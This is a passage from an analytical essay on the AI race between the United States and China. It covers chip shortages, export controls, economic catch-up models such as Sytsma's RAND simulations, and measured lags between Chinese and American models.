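If this continues, Qi expects the gap to change from a fairly steady number of months into a lasting difference in research speed. He says there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened, and that nobody should infer a permanent American lead. His argument is mainly about language models. In video generation and robotics, he thinks China's large video platforms and factories could give it data that American companies lack.

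Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, stay hard to copy for decades because they require specialised factories, enormous investment and skills that nobody has fully written down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and the hiring of researchers.

This describes AI's recent history well, but a leader can restrict papers and access and depend on fewer researchers. Its advantage would then rest on secret code, accumulated data and models that only it can use, and AI would become more like chipmaking machines. Arbel and Tokson published their essay in May 2026, five months before Anthropic announced its new defences.

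They also doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead. They argue that returns usually diminish and that shortages of hardware and electricity will eventually limit everyone, so followers should soon catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. That is right if the returns to research are below 1, but if they are above 1, a follower that starts self-improvement later falls further behind. It then needs leaks to catch up, just when the leader has the most reason to prevent them.

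Competition among the leaders may help followers more than any leak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell to many of the same customers, so a company that withholds its best model risks losing them to a rival that releases its own. But if one company got so far ahead that its second-best model beat everything else on the market, it could keep the best one to itself and lose little.

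## When can a shortage of computing power no longer be made up?

A follower that has copied a method still needs enough chips to use it. During a takeoff, AI research would use compute in three ways:

- **Training models.** A large training run needs thousands of chips that work together as one machine.
- **Running experiments.** Researchers train many smaller models to learn which ideas to use in the next large one.
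- **Running AI researchers.** Every copy of an automated researcher needs chips for as long as it works.

A shortage of chips does much more harm once AI systems do the research. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips can still hire as many human researchers as the leader, but it can run only about a tenth as many AI researchers.

Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both companies employ the same number of people, ten times the compute makes the leader's research about 2.8 times as fast. If AI does all the work, the extra compute also gives the leader ten times the labour, so its research is ten times as fast. With Davidson and Houlden's allowance for duplicated work, it is still about 5.6 times as fast.

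Better software multiplies the leader's advantage in chips. If the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower, and its models do four times as much research per chip, it gets 40 times as much research done. To match that, the follower would need 40 times its present chips, much better software, or some of both. But a leader with many customers has to use some of its chips to serve them. If serving customers takes half the leader's chips and none of the follower's, a tenfold advantage in chips becomes a fivefold advantage in chips for research.

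### How short of compute China is

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes the chips it makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, was roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million.

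The gap in new chips is much wider. Epoch AI compares Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Compute, 2028, if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

Huawei's share of the two companies' output matters more each year, because old chips quickly become a small part of total compute. Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is larger than Stanford HAI's (2026) figure for the whole world's AI compute, 17.1 million H100-equivalents. New capacity sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A country that kept all its chips but could not get new ones would soon have far less than 10% of the total.

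Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's.

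The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Chinese factories make enough HBM for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, and about half of the 1.5 million use slower memory instead. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, compete with Huawei for this supply.

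More memory would not close the gap. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China's HBM production grows 18-fold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may already make in 2028.

The shortage is worst for training. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. Running a finished model often depends less on a chip's computing speed than on how fast it can read its memory, where Huawei is less far behind. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the chips it produced in 2028 would have about 3% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, compared with 1% of the computing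 speed. So a Chinese developer may find it somewhat easier to run AI systems that do research than to train better ones.

### What the export controls allow

The quickest way for China to reduce its shortage would be to buy American chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security made this easier in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that it would refuse certain exports to China with a case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of each product to China at half of the shipments to American customers.

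By May, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. None had shipped, partly because of the Chinese government's security concerns, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In November, Nvidia still assumed it would have no revenue from data-centre chip sales to China in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

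CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculates that selling China three million H200s would give it more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the purchase would more than double the two million H100-equivalents that China had at the end of 2025. The American and Chinese governments would both have to consent to the sale.

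Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres. This compute is in addition to China's 10% share, and Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allowed such rentals in April. Under guidance that BIS (2026) issued in May, a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates, so it could not get around the controls by buying chips for its own data centres abroad.

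Since 19 November, a new American rule has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above this level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

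Renting is therefore the fastest way to add compute, but a follower can also lose rented compute in ninety days, which is less time than it takes to replace the chips by any other route. If the US government became alarmed during a takeoff, it could reduce a Chinese follower's compute just when the follower needed more.

The rules could loosen again. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Days earlier, Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The article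 adds that members of Congress want tougher laws. The success of a follower that relies on American chips therefore depends on American politics as well as on the pace of AI.

### How long it takes to add chips

A follower can no longer make up its shortage if noticing the takeoff and adding enough compute take longer than the leader needs to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the leader needs W months from the start of the takeoff, and the follower needs N months to notice it and B more months to add the compute. The follower is too late if N + B is greater than W.

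B depends on where the extra compute comes from:

| Way of adding compute | Delay |
|---|---|
| Move chips from other work to research | Days to weeks |
| Make more chips in existing plants | About 5 months |
| Bring better chip technology into existing plants | Many months |
| Build new chip plants | Years |

The five months are Epoch AI's assumption for the time from starting a memory wafer to finishing a chip. The two longest delays come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

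The chips also need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives an idea of how fast China is building data centres. The one it describes, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% as many as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that the Inner Mongolia site will have 141,000 in early 2028. At that rate, its capacity would double in about a year and a half.

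Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and both double their stock every year. The follower doubles its investment in new chips on the day it notices a takeoff. The first extra chips start running 18 months later.

| Months after noticing | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 12 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 18 | 28 | 2.8 | 10 |
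| 24 | 40 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 36 | 80 | 13.2 | 6.1 |

The extra money has no effect for 18 months. After that, the leader's advantage falls slowly toward 5, but never below it unless the follower raises its investment again. If the follower ordered the extra chips at the start of a one-year takeoff, they would arrive six months after it ended. To have them at the start, the follower would have to order them 18 months earlier.

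The follower may also be unable to add chips fast enough to offset the leader's software gains. If the leader's software advantage doubles every three months, the follower's stock of chips must double relative to the leader's every three months just to keep the difference in research work the same. However, the whole industry's sales of new computing capacity take nine months to double.

Followers that American export controls don't target, such as European companies, can order Nvidia's chips but have to compete for them. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it has already reserved much of what those suppliers can make. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia takes about half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026.

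A leading AI company can increase its compute faster than the world total grows because it can acquire chips that already exist. Epoch AI explains that the top AI companies don't use most of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing theirs much faster than the world total. During a takeoff, they could rent or buy more of the existing compute without waiting for a new chip plant. Once they held most of it, their further growth would depend on chip production.

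A follower therefore has good reason to build before it knows whether it will need the capacity. Sytsma (2026) modeled two competing economies in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* and found that the follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. He warns that the time to act may be shorter than governments usually take to make policy.

### When fewer chips mean less knowledge

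A shortage of chips can also leave a follower with worse methods, because some methods help more in larger training runs. Epoch AI discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. In training runs of 10^15 calculations, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to do as well as the transformer. At 3 × 10^16 calculations, it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10^23 calculations, the LSTM would need over 20,000 times as much.

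Between the two measured sizes, the transformer's advantage grew about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If a new method followed the same pattern, a leader with ten times the follower's training compute would perform as if it had 26 times as much, even though both used that method.

The follower might also fail to discover the method. Suppose an idea does nothing for a small model but makes a very large one twice as efficient to train. A leader that tests the idea at large scale will adopt it, while a follower that can run only small tests will see no benefit and drop it. More AI researchers won't help, because they can't run the large experiment either. The follower can then learn the method only by copying the leader, and a leaked description may not convince it if its own tests show no effect.

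The evidence for this is limited. The experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on extending a trend across five orders of magnitude. Most of the gain came from two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Companies published both, so followers could use them without having to discover them. The knowledge gap becomes serious only if leaders keep such findings secret.

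Better data may also explain more of the recent progress than new algorithms do. Epoch AI points out that models kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. A follower needs less compute to copy data than to run large experiments. In an early demonstration of distillation, the small model DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the model it was trained to imitate, with about 3% of the training compute.

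### Ways around the shortage

Scarcity gives Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of each chip. Epoch AI thinks this could gradually improve Huawei's products, because developers who push the chips to their limits would find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them. The chips would then be more useful for the next models. For now, Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

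Small models can also do well. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but gets similar results on several benchmarks, thanks to carefully selected training data. Such efficiency helps a follower that needs a cheap, useful model. It helps less in a race to automate research, because a leader can use the same methods on far more chips. Efficiency narrows the gap only if the follower finds improvements that the leader can't copy, or if extra compute stops bringing much benefit.

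A government could concentrate its country's chips in one project. The American share of 72% is spread over many companies and uses. If the leading American developer had a seventh of that share, all the AI compute in China would be about enough to match it. China's chips are of different types and sit in many data centres, so they are hard to combine for one large training run. But they would still be useful for running AI systems that do research, because those systems can work in separate places.

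Pooling compute would be much faster than building more, and it is probably China's best emergency measure. It would also take chips away from the factories, robots and businesses that the Chinese strategy depends on. If Washington pooled American compute in response, the ratio would go back to seven to one.

A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop the leader from adding chips, since TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones there. The follower's gain would be limited, because the leader would keep its existing chips and the follower's own supply could be disrupted too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply disruptions as the United States.

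### If chip factories decide the outcome

The case for a Chinese recovery is strongest if better software alone can't produce a takeoff. Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops, in which better AI helps to produce still better AI:

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Months, to train a new model | About 50% |
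| Chip technology | The design and quality of chips | Many months, to update plants and make the chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots building and running the plants | Years, to build new plants | About 80% |

Forethought calls these probabilities very rough. They apply only if AI has fully automated the work in each loop and neither regulation nor conflict interferes.

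An intelligence explosion driven by software alone would most likely happen first in the United States. If it also needed better chip technology, it would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines. If it needed many more chips as well, mines, power stations, robots and factories would matter far more, and Forethought thinks countries like China and the Gulf states might play a larger part because of their industry and looser regulation.

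Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold before the energy available on Earth limited it. A country that could build chip plants much faster than its rivals might therefore overcome even a tenfold shortage of computing power. To do this, China would first need to make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which Epoch AI does not expect until after 2030.

Chip production is also likely to be the last loop that AI automates, because it needs capable robots as well as software. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate by themselves, so AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more chip plants. A follower would then have years to respond, and China's factories could be an advantage.

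In another scenario, software rapidly becomes about a thousand times as efficient, and the slower loops drive progress after that burst. China would enter that later period with weaker AI, while the leader could use its stronger models to design robots and plants for itself and its allies. The delays would probably shorten as AI improved. But even if building a chip plant took one year instead of three, a plant begun at the start of a six-month burst would open six months after the burst ended.

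## What do models of a leader and a follower show about permanent divergence?

When a leader speeds up, it pulls further ahead of its followers. The gap may then settle at a new level or keep growing permanently. Economists have studied these two outcomes since the 1960s, mostly to explain why some poor countries catch up with rich ones while others fall further behind. The outcome depends largely on how strongly a follower's growth responds to being behind.

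### Two equations for catching up

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, started from the observation that better-educated American farmers adopted new techniques sooner. In their model, a follower improves faster when it has more left to adopt. If L is the frontier of technology and F is the level the follower has reached, then:

follower's growth rate = c × (L/F − 1)

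The constant c measures how well the follower absorbs new technology. A follower at half the frontier level grows at rate c, and one at a tenth grows at 9c. So however fast the frontier grows, the follower eventually falls far enough behind to grow equally fast, and the ratio L/F stops rising. L/F − 1 then equals the frontier's growth rate divided by c, so a faster frontier leaves the follower further behind.

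AI developers show some of this pattern. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that developers tend to improve more in the capabilities where they lag behind competitors.

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, studied a variant that looks almost the same:

follower's growth rate = g + c × (1 − F/L)

Here g is the growth the follower achieves through its own innovation, and L is the leading country's level. The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so copying adds at most c to the follower's growth, even if the leader's level is a thousand times the follower's. If the leader grows faster than g + c, the follower falls behind permanently. One possible reason for the limit on copying is that the most advanced technology may be of little use to a country without the skills or equipment it requires. An AI developer with too few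 chips to use the leader's methods has a similar problem.

A follower can do equally well under both equations until the leader speeds up. Suppose the follower only copies, and trails by seven months while the leader's technology doubles every 12 months. With a suitable c, either equation gives the leader a stable advantage of 1.5. The table shows where that advantage settles if the leader speeds up and c stays the same.

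| Leader's doubling time | Advantage under Nelson and Phelps's equation | Advantage under Benhabib and Spiegel's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 3.6 months | 2.7 | grows without limit |
| 1 month | 7.0 | grows without limit |

Under the second equation, the follower falls permanently behind once the doubling time drops below about four months, with the exact threshold depending on the starting point. Under the first equation, the lag falls from seven months to less than three even as the leader's advantage more than quadruples. A long record of steady following isn't enough to determine which equation applies. Under either one, the follower would keep its relative position only if c rose in proportion to the leader's growth rate, for example because AI made copying faster.

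Benhabib and Spiegel compared the equations using the productivity of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, and the data favoured the second. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with the United States. Twenty-seven countries fell short, and productivity in 22 of them grew more slowly than in the United States over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel acknowledge that this comparison isn't a formal test, and they estimated the threshold from the same data.

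By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold, which had risen slightly. The others had risen above it by educating more people. So a follower falls behind permanently only if its ability to absorb technology stays too low. But these countries had 35 years to raise that ability, and a follower in a fast takeoff might have one year.

*Agreements Have a Clock* applies the first kind of catching up to AI. Its follower closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month by copying and also does some of its own research. At the start, copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader moves at a constant speed, the gap settles at the difference between the leader's speed and the speed of the follower's own research, divided by 0.106.

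Suppose the gap between leader and follower has settled, with copying supplying 81% of the follower's progress, and the leader then doubles its speed. If the follower's own research doesn't speed up, the gap will settle at 2.2 times its old size. Half of that increase takes about six and a half months. In a takeoff that keeps accelerating, the leader will have sped up again by then, so the gap never settles.

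### When a lead feeds itself

Both equations treat the leader's growth as given, but in Sytsma's RAND model, a leader can grow faster because it is already ahead. Sytsma asks when this produces a "decisive economic advantage", meaning a lead that reinforces itself until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. This is narrower than a decisive strategic advantage, because a country can be far richer than a rival and still be unable to coerce it.

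The model tracks three gaps between two economies:

- **Technology:** how good each side's AI is.
- **Deployment:** how widely each side uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware:** how much physical capacity each side has to run AI.

Together with ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, these determine the gap in income per person. Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader is twice as far along, and 4.6 means a hundred times. The technology gap follows this equation:

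yearly change in technology gap = φ + λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

The term φ is a head start that fades. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. If the leader lacks the hardware for all the AI it wants to use, only the AI it can run counts.

The most important term is λx, which describes how the technology gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, knowledge spreads and the gap shrinks, halving in about five years at −0.14 if nothing else affects it. If λx is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI faster than the follower can copy it. At 0.5, the gap doubles in 1.4 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two.

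The other two gaps have similar equations. Better technology leads to wider deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Without such support, the deployment and hardware gaps shrink at rates set by λz and λh, which are always negative in the simulations. The gaps then grow without limit in any of these cases:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| λx > 0 | The leader's better AI speeds up its AI research by more than copying helps the follower. |
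| βρ > λxλz | Using AI improves it, and better AI gets used more. This cycle is stronger than the copying and market saturation that shrink the two gaps. |
| βμ > λx(λh + μ) | The leader spends its extra income on hardware, runs more AI and learns from it. This cycle is stronger than the forces that shrink the technology and hardware gaps. |

The second condition applies when hardware is plentiful. The third applies when hardware limits deployment and investment responds quickly to higher productivity. If investment responds slowly, the condition is more complicated but the cycle is the same.

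In the second and third cases, a follower can copy well and still lose. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each halve in three and a half years without support, so λx and λz are both −0.2. If β and ρ are both 0.3, the gaps still grow because the product of β and ρ (0.09) exceeds the product of λx and λz (0.04).

The hardware cycle needs much more investment. Sytsma lets μ range from 0.003 to 0.1, which corresponds to extra spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of GDP a year. If λx and λh are both −0.2, the leader would have to spend more than about 3% of GDP, even with β at 1, the highest value he considers. At 0.3%, which he bases on recent spending, the cycle would be far too weak.

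### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the leader's head start and whether investment responded quickly or slowly.

| Head start | Runs that converge (fast investment) | Runs that converge (slow investment) | Runs with a hundredfold income gap (fast investment) | Runs with a hundredfold income gap (slow investment) |
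|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

About 20% of runs converged, however long the head start. The rest diverged, but in those that never reached a hundredfold gap, the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years.

About half of all runs (2,024) reached a hundredfold gap, and 96% of these had a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it through the hardware cycle, and only two through the cycle between technology and deployment. That second cycle can start a divergence, but the leader usually runs short of hardware as its use of AI grows, and the hardware cycle drives the divergence from then on.

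The ranges Sytsma chose largely determine these totals. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of draws were positive. A positive λx is enough to cause divergence, so all of those runs had to diverge. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how likely divergence is in the real world, and Sytsma doesn't present it as a forecast.

Comparing runs with and without a positive λx is more informative. The sampling range implies that about 2,500 runs had a positive λx, and roughly 78% of these reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the other 1,500. If only one run in ten had drawn a positive λx, about 13% of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap instead of 51%, and self-reinforcing technology would have been present in about 61% of those cases instead of 96%.

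### How much a late response can do

Sytsma also tested two responses the follower could make once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's technology and restricts its hardware, while "ecosystem containment" limits how widely the leader can deploy its AI in other countries. He applied these responses to the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap and counted how many no longer reached that gap by year 20.

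| Response at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap avoided, λx positive | Hundredfold gap avoided, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Strong denial disrupts the hardware cycle at several points, which is why it works so well when technology doesn't reinforce itself. The percentages in that column come from only about 80 runs, but the contrast is too large to be due to chance. Where strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without self-reinforcement and 1.3 years with it.

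Strong denial usually fails against self-reinforcing technology partly because it lowers λx by only 0.06. That could turn a positive λx negative only if it was below 0.06, which covers 12% of the positive range, and the policy succeeded in 11.5% of cases. The similarity suggests that a late response fails mainly because it leaves the feedback positive. This is only rough evidence, since denial also changes other coefficients and runs with a low λx were less likely to reach a hundredfold gap in the first place. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would probably do much better, if one exists.

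In the real contest, the closest thing to denial is American export controls, which the leader uses against the follower. To do the same, China would need control over something America can't easily replace. But the model includes only gaps, so a follower could also lower λx by copying faster, or shrink the hardware gap by building more. Sytsma didn't simulate these responses separately.

### How far to trust the model

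Sytsma sets the upper limit of λx at 0.5 by assuming that only the leader automates its AI research, and that automation makes the leader's software improve four times as fast. He also assumes that half of software progress is relevant to the technology gap, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as an advantage after copying. The calculation gives 0.53 a year.

A follower seven months behind would probably automate its own research long before the 20 years were over. The calculation also measures how fast the leader pulls away, whereas λx measures how much that speed rises as the gap widens. The two are equal only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. At larger gaps, the leader pulls away faster in the model than the calculation supports. Once both sides have automated their research, a better test of whether the technology gap reinforces itself is whether the returns to research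 are above 1.

The model is also linear, with constant coefficients throughout a run. Sytsma notes that if copying became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but remain finite. That would bring the model closer to Nelson and Phelps's equation. But Benhabib and Spiegel's data suggest that copying helps a distant follower less than that equation implies, so a more realistic model could leave the follower either better or worse off than this one does.

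Assuming constant coefficients is a bigger problem for any claim that divergence is permanent, because research gets harder as capability approaches a limit. In Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that share little with each other gradually drift apart as the one with the strongest internal feedback compounds its gains. The limit then ends that advantage unless a breakthrough raises the limit.

A short burst would have only a modest effect in Sytsma's model. If λx were 0.5 for two years and then turned negative, a 20% lead in technology would, without the other cycles, grow to 64% and then start to shrink. Sytsma's report describes falling behind as "essentially permanent" in its opening pages, but the model fits better with the report's conclusion, which says that conditions can change and that a follower can, in principle, challenge the leader again.

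Even the explosive runs are slow compared with a fast takeoff. With a positive λx, runs that reach a hundredfold income gap take about ten years on average. In a summary of the report, Sytsma says that some take as little as three years and that the median for runs without self-reinforcing technology is about 14.5 years. A one-year takeoff would end before most of these runs had moved far toward that gap.

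Ten years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a follower would have. Income grows only as businesses adopt AI and build things with it, so a leader could gain an enormous advantage in software, and perhaps use it militarily, while incomes had barely changed. A fivefold income gap would then appear long after the leader had gained its advantage. The model also leaves out allies, military power and trade in goods, and assumes that AI can replace people in all work. When Sytsma relaxed that last assumption, a decisive advantage remained possible, but its timing could change.

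The slower cycles could favour a country other than the one with the best models. Sytsma suggests that China could gain an economic advantage from its ability to deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. This supports China's focus on applications, if the technology gap doesn't reinforce itself.

### The direction of the feedback and the value of acting early

In a model like this, a head start affects how large the gap is, and the feedback determines whether it grows. This doesn't depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. Suppose the leader starts 20% ahead and λx is 0.3, with no other cycle at work. The lead reaches a hundredfold after about 11 years. If the leader had started 44% ahead, which is twice the gap in logarithms, it would reach that lead about 2.3 years sooner. If λx were −0.3, either lead would shrink to less than 2% in ten years.

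A follower should therefore worry less about being seven months behind than about whether being behind is starting to make it fall further behind. Public rankings up to September 2026 suggested that this wasn't happening. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* compared scores on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. From July 2024, the gap between the best model and the tenth best fell by 53%, and the gap between the best and the fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, so the crowding near the top wasn't just the result of companies releasing more models.

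That is evidence of catching up among released models, but it can't show how far ahead a leader's internal models are. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls the evidence on the gap between expensive proprietary models and cheaper open ones sparse and mixed, and notes that the result depends on how much one values different levels of capability. The feedback could also turn positive later, when AI does more of the research.

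Acting early also helps even if the criticisms are right, because any self-reinforcing gap leaves less time to respond as it grows. If the logarithm of the income gap grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, a fivefold gap becomes a hundredfold gap in about 3.5 years, while a twofold gap takes 6.3 years. A follower that acts at a twofold gap therefore has almost twice as long for its policy to work. In Sytsma's runs with self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it began early, compared with 11.5% if it began at a fivefold gap.

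Sytsma goes further and says that weak action early beats strong action late, but his results don't support this in every case. When technology didn't reinforce itself, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early starting points, so a follower could wait a little if it were sure that it faced only the slower cycles.

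## Has the gap between Chinese and American models begun to widen?

The capability gap has probably widened since the summer of 2026, but the time lag hasn't clearly grown. Since early 2025, Chinese models have mostly stayed four to eight months behind American ones, while the gap on a given day has ranged from about 3 to 11 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Published estimates of the lag in 2026 range from a few weeks to eight months because they use different tests and rules for deciding when a follower has caught up.

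### Epoch AI's record

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap between those dates averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. The longest lag came early, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024.

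Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is a useful second measure. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 points over almost three years. For January to May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points.

These lags are shorter than the seven months for Chinese models partly because American companies, such as Meta, also publish open models. Another reason is that the May analysis counted an open model as level unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and the open model had to score higher in only 5% of these recalculations. If the open model had needed the higher score outright, the average lag would have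 been six months.

### How many months are eight points?

The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, an 8-point rise takes almost seven months, but the measured lag was four months.

One reason is that the frontier had been rising faster than its long-run average. Between OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and its GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose from 150.3 to 161.7, or about 21 points a year. At that pace, 8 points take 4.6 months. The other, probably more important, reason is the lenient rule for catching up, since the stricter rule gives six months for the same models.

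| How to turn the 8 points into a lag | Lag |
|---|---|
| Divide by 14 points a year | 6.9 months |
| Divide by 21 points a year | 4.6 months |
| Find when closed models last scored no higher | 6 months |
| Find when closed models were last not significantly better | 4 months |

A seven-month lag in one study and a four-month lag in another may therefore differ because the studies used different methods. Converting months into points is just as risky. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be a gap of less than 5 points, far below the 8 that Epoch AI measured.

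The scores also change as Epoch AI adds benchmark results. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points in May and 10.7 points by August.

Using only the August scores avoids this problem. The table below compares the best American and Chinese models on seven dates. The lag is a range because each Chinese score falls between those of two successive American frontier models. The shorter lag is measured from the release of the stronger American model, and the longer lag from the release of the weaker one.

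| Date | Best Chinese model | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3 points | 1.5–4.7 months |
| 1 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 7 points | 4.4–7.6 months |
| 1 August 2025 | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 3 points | 3.5–4.0 months |
| 1 November 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 5 points | 6.5–7.1 months |
| 1 February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 7 points | 5.8–7.8 months |
| 1 May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 11 points | 5.4–6.8 months |
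| 1 August 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 points | 4.9–5.8 months |

Between November 2025 and May 2026, the capability gap doubled because the American frontier was rising faster, though Chinese models stayed about six or seven months behind. Kimi K3 then halved the gap. One release can evidently move the gap by 5 points or more, so no single model is good evidence of a trend.

### Tests that developers haven't seen

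The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months.

CAISI (2026) estimates model capability and task difficulty together, as the ECI does. On its scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

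CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and two of them were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. V4 Pro did much worse on those:

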